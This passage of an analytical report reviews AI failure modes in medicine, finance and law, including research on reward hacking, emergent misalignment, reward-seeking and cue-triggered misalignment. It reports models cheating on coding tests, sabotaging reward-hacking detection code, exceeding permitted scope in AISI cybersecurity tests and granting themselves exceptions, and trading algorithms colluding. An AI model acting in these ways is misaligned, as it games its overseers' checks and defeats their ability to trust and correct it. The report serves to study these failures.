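The detectors' average AUROC was 0.783 within a subject and 0.563 across subjects. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, so the margin above chance fell from 0.283 to 0.063, a loss of nearly 80%. Vaddi and Vaddi give the loss as about 28%, which is the drop in the full score. Code does not explain the gap, which is slightly larger when code is excluded (0.823 within a subject and 0.590 across subjects). All five models showed a gap, from 0.160 in Llama-3.1-8B to 0.294 in Phi-3.5-mini. The study covers only two of this report's sectors, law and finance, and between them the detectors scored 0.556 in one direction and 0.595 in the other.

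Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that hallucination has no single mechanism and that different subjects involve different populations of neurons. The detectors clearly fail to transfer between subjects, but this explanation is much less certain, because the six subjects, which do not include medicine, are also six different tasks. The general knowledge questions call for a short free answer, while the financial questions ask whether a sentence from the news is positive, negative or neutral for a company. A model that labels a neutral sentence "positive" has made a mistake but has not invented anything, so there is no obvious reason why a detector of such mistakes should also catch an invented revenue figure.

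The best transfers also indicate that the type of task may matter. Transfer between law and science was far better than between any other pair, at 0.698 in one direction and 0.722 in the other. The researchers suggest that both subjects need structured reasoning. Law and science are also the only multiple-choice datasets of the six.

Some transfers scored below 0.5, meaning the detector tended to flag correct answers as errors. For Nemotron-Mini-4B, the detector trained on code scored 0.210 on moral judgement. Vaddi and Vaddi read this as a sign that neurons linked to errors in one subject are linked to correct answers in another. The detectors may instead have learned to recognise a particular answer. If a model's errors on one yes-or-no task are nearly all mistaken yeses, much as UltraMedical's were, a detector can score well just by recognising a yes. It will then do worse than chance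 on a task where the errors are mostly mistaken noes. Small samples may also contribute, since some tests used as few as 26 questions.

The choice of neurons is not very stable either. When the researchers retrained a classifier on the same subject with a different random seed, two versions shared on average only 47% of the neurons that either used. Asking the models to reason step by step also changed the selection. In Nemotron, the number of neurons chosen for general knowledge fell from 131 to 55. Because a new seed or prompt can change which neurons a classifier picks, finding different neurons for law and finance does not establish that the mechanisms differ.

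The researchers also tried to change the behaviour of three of the models by switching the chosen neurons off or multiplying their activity by up to three. They counted the errors on 200 new questions per subject. Switching the neurons off changed the error rate within a subject by 0.19 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, and amplifying them had no larger effect. The neurons therefore seem to accompany errors without doing much to cause them, as Vaddi and Vaddi accept, so a difference in neurons between subjects is poor evidence that the errors have different causes. The result also weakens the researchers' warning that suppressing the wrong subject's neurons could increase errors, because suppression had almost no effect in any subject.

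The study can't rule out that bigger models represent their own uncertainty in a more general way. But it does show that a company that buys a detector built on trivia questions should not expect it to work on contracts or accounts until someone has tested it on them.

### A shared incentive without a shared detector

The incentive to guess is the same in every subject, but error detectors mostly fail outside their own subject. These findings are compatible because the incentive affects what a model does when it is unsure, while a detector has to identify that the model is unsure or wrong from signs that depend on the question.

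Suppose training has taught a model to always give its best guess. When it half remembers a drug dose, it gives the most likely number. When it has to work out whether a chain of regulations leaves an old rule in force, it loses track at the third step and answers anyway. When it looks up a figure in a company report, it takes one from the wrong year. The model gives all three wrong answers because it never declines, but the first error came from weak memory, the second from faulty reasoning and the third from careless reading. These errors need not leave similar traces in the model's activity or its stated confidence, so a detector trained on the first kind could easily miss the other two.

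The differences also need not follow the boundaries between sectors. A model can get a doctor's question wrong through faulty reasoning and a lawyer's through faulty recall. A detector trained on recall failures in medicine might then work better on legal citations than on diagnoses. The estimators trained on one medical exam failed on another, and the neuron detectors transferred best between two multiple-choice tests. Both results fit this explanation, though neither study was designed to test it.

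Failure on the transfer test is therefore much stronger evidence against a shared detector than against a shared incentive. To test the incentive better, developers could change the scoring during training to penalise wrong answers to medical questions only, then check whether the model also declines more of the legal and financial questions it would otherwise get wrong. Kalai and colleagues changed only the instructions, and only for general factual questions, so their experiment shows how scoring affects the choice of a model but not how far a changed incentive would spread.

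## Specification gaming in healthcare, finance and law

If a test gives no credit for "I don't know", a model can score better by guessing, even though the test is meant to identify which model gives reliable answers. This is a simple case of specification gaming, which can happen wherever people judge a system by a number, including in hospitals, insurance companies, trading firms and courts.

### Three ways to miss the purpose of a measure

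If a hospital wants its patients to recover and judges an AI scheduling system by how few of them return within 30 days, at least three things can go wrong.

- **Poor proxy.** Some patients who get worse die at home or go to another hospital, so a low return rate can hide bad care even if nobody games it.
- **Learned exploitation.** The system discovers that booking follow-up visits on day 31 improves its score.
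- **Conflicting aims.** The hospital earns a bonus for low return rates and uses the system to avoid admitting the sickest patients. The system does what its owner wants, but the public wants something else.

These problems need different remedies. A better measure fixes a poor proxy, but it may not stop learned exploitation, because the system can learn to exploit gaps in the new measure too. Where aims conflict, a better measure can do harm by making the system pursue the wrong aim more effectively. Only learned exploitation is clearly an alignment failure, because the system has found a way to score well that its developers did not intend.

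Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy argue in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that many rewards are faulty because they reflect people's beliefs about how to reach their goals as well as the goals themselves. For example, a reward might combine an end, healthy patients, with a means, few return visits.

Choosing options with very high scores also favours errors that raise the score. Suppose a score equals true quality plus an unrelated error, and both follow a normal distribution with the same spread. Options that score 2 points above average are, on average, 1 point better in quality, and the other point is error. In general, the average share of a score's distance above the mean that comes from quality is q² / (q² + e²), where q and e are the standard deviations of quality and error. A system that can increase the error directly, as with the day-31 bookings, can raise its score without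 improving quality.

### Health costs and arrests as poor proxies

The standard example of a poor proxy in healthcare predates today's language models. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied software that helped US health systems choose patients for extra care. The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost, and patients above the 97th percentile for predicted cost qualified automatically.

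The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital. Black and white patients with the same score later cost about the same, so the software predicted costs well. But the Black patients were sicker, averaging 4.8 chronic conditions at the 97th percentile of scores, compared with 3.8 for white patients. The health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because Black patients had more trouble getting care. Giving equally sick patients equal chances of qualifying would have raised the Black share of those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

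Obermeyer and colleagues then trained new predictors on the same kind of data but with different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. Working with the manufacturer, the researchers found that a target combining health and cost removed 84% of the bias. The original software had been predicting the wrong quantity and had not learned to exploit anything.

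Courts have a similar problem with software that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending. These tools usually predict whether police will arrest the person again, because courts have records of arrests and not of all crimes. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) examined reports of violent crime in 16 US states. Whether police were more likely to arrest white or Black offenders depended on the details of the crime, and arrest rates also varied widely by place and type of offence. Even a perfect forecast of arrests would therefore misjudge some people's risk of reoffending, and a single adjustment for race would not correct these errors.

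The health and court tools share no model or training data. They resemble each other because people in both sectors chose a quantity that was already in a database over one that was harder to measure. This is in a sense a shared cause, but it lies in how people set the task, so fixing the hospital software would not fix the court software.

### The litigation over nH Predict

A dispute about insurance software is harder to classify. The software, naviHealth's nH Predict, compares a patient with similar past patients to estimate, among other things, how long the patient will stay in a skilled nursing facility. UnitedHealth Group, which owns the largest US health insurer, bought naviHealth in 2020. The dispute concerns UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans that provide the benefits of Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people.

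Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. In their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), they allege that the company used a tool called nH Predict in place of doctors to cut off care. They also allege that the company set targets to keep stays within 1% of the predicted length, and disciplined or dismissed employees who departed from the predictions. Humana's customers make similar allegations about the same tool in their own *Class Action Complaint* (2024).

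If UnitedHealth did apply such a target to individual patients, even an accurate tool would have caused harm. Similar patients might stay 20 days on average, while some need 10 and others 40. A 1% target would let a patient's stay differ from that average by about five hours.

The plaintiffs' best-known allegation is that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. They base this on their belief that more than 90% of appealed denials are reversed, but that may overstate the error rate because people who appeal may have unusually strong cases. They also allege that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, but that figure comes from a study of Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, which are a different kind of insurance. If both figures are right, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals, which would not show how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong.

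UnitedHealth, by contrast, describes nH Predict as a tool for planning care in *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). The company says that only physicians deny coverage on medical grounds, and that they do so without relying on the tool. It says care coordinators, who can approve coverage but not deny it, use nH Predict to plan discharges and help set the dates for reviewing whether a patient still needs to stay. Even on this account, the tool could affect denials indirectly, because an earlier review lets the insurer end coverage sooner.

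No court has decided which account is right. In February 2025 a judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The remaining two, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith, depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. On March 9, 2026, a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over documents about how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' judgement (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order*, 2026). The company did not have to hand over the source code. The judge deferred the question of whether UnitedHealth uses the tool to decide coverage.

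In September 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota let UnitedHealth add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine. This doctrine broadly prevents courts from awarding damages that would second-guess a price filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs, who seek damages for overpaid premiums, had argued in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that the company raised the defence too late. The court has not yet certified the case as a class action. In its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), it set a deadline of December 31, 2026 for requesting certification and a trial-ready date of about December 6, 2027, but in the September ruling it asked both sides to propose new deadlines.

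Official investigations have revealed more about the insurer's denials than about the tool. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for requests for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, while the company was automating parts of the process. But the staff called the figures troubling whether software or people had made the decisions, and did not establish that nH Predict caused the rise.

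In July 2026, two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations wrote to UnitedHealthcare about newer findings from the health department's inspector general, based on requests from June 2024. When patients or their doctors appealed a denial of admission to a skilled nursing facility, the insurer reversed it 99.7% of the time. It also denied 66% of requests for inpatient rehabilitation, compared with an average of 41% at 16 smaller insurers.

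nH Predict may have had little to do with those figures. UnitedHealth states that naviHealth does not use the tool for inpatient rehabilitation, and the court found no evidence to the contrary. The company also states that coordinators stopped using it for admission requests in May 2023, a year before the inspector general's data. If both statements are true, UnitedHealthcare had high denial rates without it.

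The Senate staff's evidence on another insurer, CVS, shows more directly how a company's aims can conflict with a patient's. CVS tested a predictive model built to "Maximize Approvals" and found that it jeopardised profits by approving too many cases that the company thought it should deny, though a patient might have considered the model a success.

nH Predict is an example of conflicting aims if the plaintiffs are right. If UnitedHealth is right, it may not be an example of specification gaming at all. The plaintiffs blame the company's use of the tool, and do not allege that the tool itself learned to exploit a measure.

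### Trading algorithms that learn to collude

In finance, a system can harm the public without anyone planning it. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market in which several trading algorithms have some information about an asset's true value. The algorithms can't communicate, and nobody tells them to cooperate. Each learns by trial and error to maximise its own profit, yet they learn to trade cautiously and earn more than they would if they competed.

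A simplified example shows why caution is profitable. Two traders know that an asset is worth $1 more than its current price. If they buy amounts x and y, the price rises by x + y dollars, so the first trader's profit is (1 − x − y)x.

| What the traders do | Amounts bought | First trader's profit | Rise in price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compete | 1/3 each | $0.111 | $0.67 |
| Both hold back | 1/4 each | $0.125 | $0.50 |
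| Only the second holds back | 3/8 and 1/4 | $0.141 | $0.63 |

Two traders both earn more if each buys less, but each is then tempted to buy more. The public loses when they both buy less because the price stays further from the asset's true value.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji found two ways in which the algorithms sustain this caution. In the first, when there is little random trading, an algorithm can infer from the price that a rival has probably traded too aggressively. It then trades aggressively itself for a while, which makes abandoning caution unprofitable. The algorithms learn this pattern of threat and punishment without any agreement.

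When random trading is heavy, prices are too noisy for punishment to work, and the caution comes from a flaw in how the algorithms learn. Each algorithm estimates how profitable every possible trade is and usually chooses the best. If a large order loses a lot of money through bad luck, the algorithm rates large orders poorly and rarely tries them again, so it has little chance to correct the estimate. When luck makes a trade look too good, the algorithm keeps choosing it and soon corrects the error. All the algorithms have the same bias, so they all become too cautious, which the researchers call "artificial stupidity".

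Punishment is mainly a case of conflicting aims, because the algorithms' owners want these profits and competitive markets are supposed to prevent them. The profits are real, so the algorithms are not gaming the measure their owners gave them. The learning flaw is closer to a lack of skill, because one algorithm could probably earn more by trading more aggressively while its rivals stayed cautious.

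This kind of collusion depends on markets, which are not limited to finance. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had language models set prices for competing sellers, and the models arrived at prices above the competitive level without instructions to collude. Hospitals and law firms also compete on price, so pricing software could produce the same result there. Diagnosing patients and drafting contracts don't involve tracking market prices or punishing rivals, so these tasks lack the conditions for this kind of collusion.

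The learning flaw could also appear outside markets. A system that learned from noisy results which treatment works best could give up on a good but risky treatment after a few patients did badly by chance, which would harm patients even though no cartel formed. However, both studies used simulated markets, and the algorithms in Dou, Goldstein and Ji's study are far simpler than language models, so neither study shows how common such failures are in practice.

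### Whether gaming learned in one setting spreads

None of these medical, financial and legal examples is a clear case of a language model learning to exploit its own training measure. The best evidence of such learning comes from coding, where developers reward a model when its program passes automatic tests, and researchers can check whether the model tampered with the tests. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* trained language models on four games with different loopholes, including flawed measures and rewards that a model could tamper with. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

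Legal work could create similar loopholes if a developer trained a model using an AI grader with a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should contain. As a hypothetical example, a rubric might give one point for citing a relevant case and another for discussing a counterargument. The model could learn to include both in every memo, whether or not they affected the outcome. If the grader checked only that each case existed, the model could also earn the point by citing a case that did not support its claim. Such training could have produced the real citations that Fan and colleagues found did not support the claims, but their study did not examine how the models were trained.

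If a habit of gaming learned in coding spread to other work, it would be a shared cause of failures in medicine, finance and law. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic researchers tested how far such a habit spreads. They gave a pre-trained model information about ways to cheat on coding tests, such as making a program exit early with a signal that every test had passed. They then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training process that they knew were vulnerable to cheating.

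At about the time the model learned to cheat on its coding tasks, it began to misbehave on unrelated tests. It cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Fine-tuning on bad advice can also cause broad misbehaviour, but here no one trained the model on harmful answers.

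Ordinary safety training only partly solved the problem. After training on chat-style prompts, the model behaved well in chat-style tests but still misbehaved when working as an agent, so a hospital that tested the model only in conversation could have missed the problem. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable worked better. It went on cheating, but misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75–90%. Cheating apparently leads to less misbehaviour of other kinds when the model does not learn it as a kind of wrongdoing.

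In this study, training in one subject changed behaviour outside it, which meets a version of the spillover test. However, Anthropic chose vulnerable tasks and taught the model about the cheats, so the result shows that spillover can happen but gives little idea of how often. The tests did not cover medical, financial or legal work.

A model could also learn to work out what its grader wants and provide it, which is broader than learning a set of cheats. This is hard to detect because graders and users usually want the same thing. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions an older example of the same difficulty, in which an AI trained to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a game level learned to run to the right instead.

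In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark and colleagues separated the two motives by fine-tuning a model on invented documents, which stated as fact that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. The paper explains why these beliefs must conflict, using the example of two ways to write a loop in code. If a model learns only that the grader prefers one way and starts using it, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that the user prefers that way too. If it also believes that the user prefers the other way, its choice shows which of them it is trying to please.

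The researchers applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more often. This tendency could matter in any sector where the model believed something was grading its work. However, o3 is now an old model, and the result comes from a single run.

Varied training may make this tendency more likely. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) presents a mathematical framework for how traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL*, an earlier and simpler model, similarly predicts that reward seeking can start out very rare and still become dominant if the training is varied enough.

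A rough calculation shows how a general strategy can become common before a narrow trick that the model initially tries more often. Reinforcement learning can strengthen a strategy only when the model tries it, so rare strategies grow slowly at first. In a simple version of such training, a strategy with a small initial probability p initially grows at a rate proportional to p² and takes a time proportional to 1/p to become common. If the same amount of training is divided equally among N kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind gets 1/N of the training, so it takes a time proportional to N/p. A strategy that works on all of them, with initial probability g, still takes a time proportional to 1/g. The general strategy therefore becomes common first if N is greater than p/g. For example, if the model initially tries the narrow trick once in 100 attempts and the general strategy once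 in 10,000, the general strategy becomes common first when there are more than 100 kinds of task.

A developer that adds graded tasks from medicine, finance and law makes its training more varied, and may hope this produces a more reliable professional assistant. If van der Weij and colleagues are right, it could also make the model more likely to learn to please graders in general, which would then be a shared cause of failures in all three sectors. Removing the loopholes from the legal tasks alone might not help much, because the other tasks would still reward pleasing the grader.

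The calculation assumes that the model treats pleasing the grader as one strategy across all those tasks, and some models may not. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, researchers built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit and found it harder than expected to teach models to cheat through reinforcement learning. They suspect that Qwen 3 models tend not to carry a habit of cheating from one coding problem to another. In their fine-tuning experiments, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models carried the habit over much more readily. If a model's cheating does not spread between coding problems, it is unlikely to spread from coding to law.

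### Cheating by current agents

Current models cheat even in tests that aren't designed to produce cheating. In its cybersecurity tests, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) counted a model as cheating if it went outside the permitted scope or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. All the frontier models tested tried to cheat, though no prompt specifically told them to, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

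Models sometimes cheated even when they were aware of the rules. GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then took them anyway, while Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself. AISI used another model to find the cheating and warns that this method may have missed some cases.

Whether an agent is cheating can depend on the setting, especially in law. NIST, the US standards agency, calls it solution contamination when an agent solves a test with information that would not be available in the situation the test imitates. DLawBench uses real court cases, so an agent with web access might find the judgment and copy its conclusion. That would spoil the test if the agent is meant to act as a lawyer advising a client before trial, when there is no judgment to look up. But a lawyer researching a decided case should read the judgment, so an agent given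 that task would not be cheating by reading it.

AISI's findings concern cybersecurity tests, so they can't show whether a model that cheats there would also cheat in medical, financial or legal work. A test covering many subjects could show this, but only if its results included a separate cheating rate for each subject.

Suppose a model goes through 25 scenarios equally often and cheats in 4% of all runs. It could be cheating occasionally in all 25 scenarios, which would suggest a general tendency that might appear in medical, financial and legal work. It could also be cheating every time in one scenario and never in the others. That would suggest a problem with one kind of task, and a bank or law firm that never used the model for that task might not encounter it.

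## Training on bad advice in one sector and its effects in others

The spillover test can show whether a failure in one subject leads to failures in others, which separate cheating rates for each subject cannot. In many such experiments, models trained on bad examples from one narrow subject also behaved badly on unrelated ones, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on computer code with hidden security flaws. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then told users to electrocute themselves and suggested violence as a way to make quick money, though the questions had nothing to do with programming.

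### Bad advice on health, law and money

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI extended the experiment to professional advice. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and personal finance. For each question, it also wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. The obviously wrong answers were often cartoonish, such as telling someone never to see a doctor.

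The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers and tested each copy on 44 questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. The grader counted a reply as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

Training models on wrong advice caused a similar degree of broad misalignment whatever the subject, and training them on correct advice caused none. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on wrong advice about car maintenance gave robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting as its first three ideas. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, and it is also harder to find in training data.

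About 23% of the test questions were about health, the health-trained models' own subject. That overlap can't explain the result, because models trained on legal advice or car maintenance did about as badly.

Reinforcement learning also produced the effect. The researchers rewarded o3-mini, a reasoning model, for inaccurate answers about health, law, cars or code, and found significant misalignment in many of these subjects. A reward is a number and contains far less information than a written example, so the researchers suspect that the training draws on something already in the model.

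To find it, they used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Theirs had 2.1 million features, learned from the kind of text GPT-4o saw in pre-training. They picked 1,000 features whose activity had risen after training on wrong advice. They then raised each feature's activity in the original model and lowered it in the misaligned ones, and kept the ten features with the strongest effects.

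The strongest of the ten features responds mainly to quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers call it the "toxic persona" feature. Raising its activity made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and lowering it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. In the main experiments, its activity rose more in every misaligned model than in any aligned one, whichever subject the model had been trained on.

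Changing one feature changed the behaviour of models trained on different subjects, which is much stronger evidence of a shared cause than similar failure rates would be. But the feature does not account for every kind of bad behaviour. Raising it made models recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase factual errors, whereas a feature linked to sarcasm could produce factual errors. The mix of bad behaviours also varied with the training data.

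Domingues and colleagues built the EMERGE benchmark to measure which misaligned behaviours a model shows after fine-tuning. It has 3,202 test items covering eight behaviours, including sycophancy, hallucination and deception, and leaves out any items on the subject of the fine-tuning. In tests of eight open-weight models and 13 training sets, models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment often differed substantially in which behaviours had changed. Two models with the same overall rate could pose different risks to a law firm if one invented more cases and the other agreed more readily with clients.

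### Why the broad change is easier to learn

Many later studies use three datasets from Turner and colleagues, made up of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless recommendations about extreme sports. The version used in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) contains 18,447 conversations across the three datasets. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, Turner and colleagues found that models with as few as 14 billion parameters could give misaligned answers 40% of the time while 99% of their answers stayed coherent. Coherence matters because a model damaged by fine-tuning may produce strange text that a judge mistakes for misalignment.

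A model trained on bad medical advice tends to become misaligned in general, not only in medicine. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) shows that training can keep the misalignment narrow by adding a KL divergence penalty, which discourages a model from moving its output probabilities away from the original model's. Compared with narrow misalignment, general misalignment fitted the training examples better, survived small disturbances better and had more influence on how the model handled ordinary pre-training text.

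Training a model on bad medical advice can also make it harmful in law and finance, perhaps because giving harmful advice in general is simpler to learn than giving it only in medicine. To limit the harm to medicine, the model must also learn to check whether a question is medical. The training set contains no good legal or financial advice, so nothing in it corrects a model that has become harmful in general.

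Soligo and colleagues also report that fine-tuning on different datasets produces the same direction in models' internal activity, and that researchers can use this direction to raise or lower misalignment. If that held generally, a detector or remedy built for bad medical advice should also work on bad financial advice.

### Restoring attention heads

In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked for the parts of the model that produce this direction. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, one each on Turner and colleagues' medical, financial and sports datasets. On 168 questions outside the training subjects, the medical copy gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time, the financial copy 34.5% and the sports copy 27.3%.

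The search focused on attention heads, components that carry information from earlier words in a text to later ones. It had five steps:

1. The researchers took 50 prompts, each with one aligned and one misaligned answer. For each fine-tuned model, they averaged the difference in internal activity between the two kinds of answer. This gave them a direction for misalignment.
2. They chose layer 23 of the model's 36 layers as the place to measure, because fine-tuning had moved all three models' activity clearly towards misalignment there.
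3. They copied the output of one head at a time from a fine-tuned model into the original model, and measured how far this moved the original towards misalignment. They did this for all 368 heads in the earlier layers and ranked them.
4. They compared the five highest-ranked heads from each model. Three heads appeared in all three lists.
5. They replaced the output of each fine-tuned model's own top five heads with the original model's output while it was writing answers. For comparison, they did the same with random sets of heads from the same layers.

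| Training data | Misaligned answers | After restoring the top five heads | After restoring random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The answers did not become less coherent, so the lower rates don't come from damaging the models. The medical result is the weakest. Using random heads also lowered that rate, though the chosen heads lowered it by 10.6 percentage points more (95% interval 1.7 to 20.2).

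The overlap is unlikely to be due to chance. If each top five were drawn at random from 368 heads, the expected number in all three lists would be 368 × (5/368)³, or about 0.001. But the models began as identical copies and trained on advice in the same format, so the same heads might change most whenever this model learns to give a new kind of advice, good or bad. Haseeb and Tahir could have tested this with a copy they fine-tuned on good medical advice, but they did not report a ranking of its heads.

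The falls in the table come from restoring all five heads in each model, including two that were not common to all three models. To test the three shared heads alone, Haseeb and Tahir copied those heads' output from one fine-tuned model into another and measured how far this made up for the loss of the second model's own heads. The financial model's heads restored 110% of the effect in the medical model, and the medical model's heads restored 59% in the financial one. These figures are based on the probabilities the models gave to fixed pairs of answers, so they don't show that the heads are interchangeable when a model writes freely.

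The study used one model with 3 billion parameters, very small by current standards, and a single training run for each dataset. The rates in the table come from nine prompts with 16 answers each. Still, restoring the heads changed what the models did, whereas switching off Vaddi and Vaddi's error-predicting neurons had almost no effect.

### Subject or type of task

The medical and financial advice datasets share a format as well as harmful content. In both, a person describes a situation and asks what to do. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this format matters.

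One study compared the misalignment directions in models trained on different data, using a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the similarity was 0.77 between models trained on bad medical advice and bad financial advice, −0.04 between medical advice and insecure code, and 0.18 between financial advice and insecure code.

The researchers then rewrote the bad medical advice as programming tasks with the same medical content. In Qwen2.5-32B, the two medical versions had a similarity of only 0.46. The original version was more similar (0.80) to another chat dataset, which expressed unpopular tastes in music and other non-medical subjects. Converting datasets between chat and code formats roughly halved the misalignment they caused.

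A remedy for one misaligned model is likely to work on only some others. Removing the medical model's own misalignment direction lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, but removing the code-trained model's direction from the medical model raised the rate to 15.28%. A hospital's remedy might work on a bank's advice service but do harm in the bank's coding tools.

Li and colleagues also found that the fine-tuned model gave worse answers to test questions that were closer to the training data, as measured in the original model's internal activity. The rank correlation averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. That probably overstates how well distance predicts the quality of any single answer, because they averaged questions in groups of up to 20 and reported the layer with the best correlation.

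When they instead told ordinary models to act evil, the correlation was close to zero on average. They conclude that fine-tuning does not make a model switch entirely to an evil persona. This conflicts with a strong version of OpenAI's explanation, but a persona feature could still play a part if it became most active on questions resembling the training data.

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on medicine and finance in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*. They combined three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising) to make 12 training sets, then fine-tuned a separate model on each set and tested each model on all 12 combinations.

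Misalignment spread easily between subjects and less evenly between tasks. It was usually highest when the test task matched the training task. Advice and tutoring also affected each other strongly, possibly because both involve telling the user what to do. So a model trained on bad medical advice is more likely to give bad financial advice than to write a bad summary of a medical article. Sycophancy also depended more on the type of task than on the subject.

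Some tasks also leave less room for harm. A model can give a plausible but dangerous answer when asked whether to make a risky investment, but it can hardly give a harmful summary of a passage of mathematics without becoming incoherent. Askin and colleagues had a judge rate how much room for harm each prompt left before seeing any answers, and models gave misaligned answers more often to prompts that left more room. The different rates across sectors may therefore partly reflect how often people in each sector ask open questions.

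Even within one subject, some examples of bad advice cause more misalignment than others. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, estimated how much each example in OpenAI's career-advice set contributed to misalignment, then retrained a model without some of them. After training on the full set, the model gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. The rate fell to about 40% without the most influential fifth of the examples and rose to almost 55% without the least influential fifth. The most influential examples differed between models, so a company can't rely on one list of the worst examples for every model it uses.

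### Misalignment hidden behind a cue

A standard safety test can miss misalignment that appears only when the prompt contains a particular cue. In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, Saxena (2026) fine-tuned three open models on harmful advice from Turner and colleagues' datasets. Every question in training ended with an instruction to put the answer between start and end tags. Saxena then asked the models eight general questions, with and without that instruction.

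| Model | Medical training, no cue | Medical training, cue | Financial training, no cue | Financial training, cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.0% | 22.8% | 16.25% | 40.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.2% | 13.0% | 13.75% | 21.25% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.0% | 12.2% | 6.25% | 32.5% |

Without the cue, the models almost never misbehaved after medical training but often did after financial training. Sports training was in between, at 1.25% to 2.5%. Rewording the medical model's instruction weakened the effect but did not remove it. In Qwen, the rate of misbehavior fell from 21.8% with the original wording to 10–11% with two paraphrases.

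Saxena suggests that financial misalignment is harder to contain because ideas such as risk and return appear throughout general knowledge. A simpler possibility is that most of the financial models' misalignment without the cue comes from one of the eight standard questions, which asks how to make a quick buck and so is close to the subject of the financial training. A model that always gave a harmful answer to that question and good answers to the other seven would score 12.5% for misalignment. The Qwen and Llama figures are slightly too high for this question to be the whole explanation.

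The amount of training and testing may also have differed. Saxena counts 1,247 harmful medical examples, whereas Haseeb and Tahir's medical run covered about 6,350. Although Saxena describes 400 answers per condition, all the financial and sports rates are multiples of 1.25%, which suggests those conditions had 80 answers each. The difference between medicine and finance is therefore uncertain, but the effect of the cue is large in both.

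In this experiment, models trained only on bad medical advice misbehaved on non-medical questions, but only when the cue was present. This could matter for professional products, which often wrap every user's question in a fixed template. If the harmful training examples used the same template, the product could misbehave even though the same model passed a general test without it.

When most of the training data is good, the subject of the bad examples can become the cue for misaligned answers. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were safe dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but when the researchers changed a question about being bored on a road trip to one about a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

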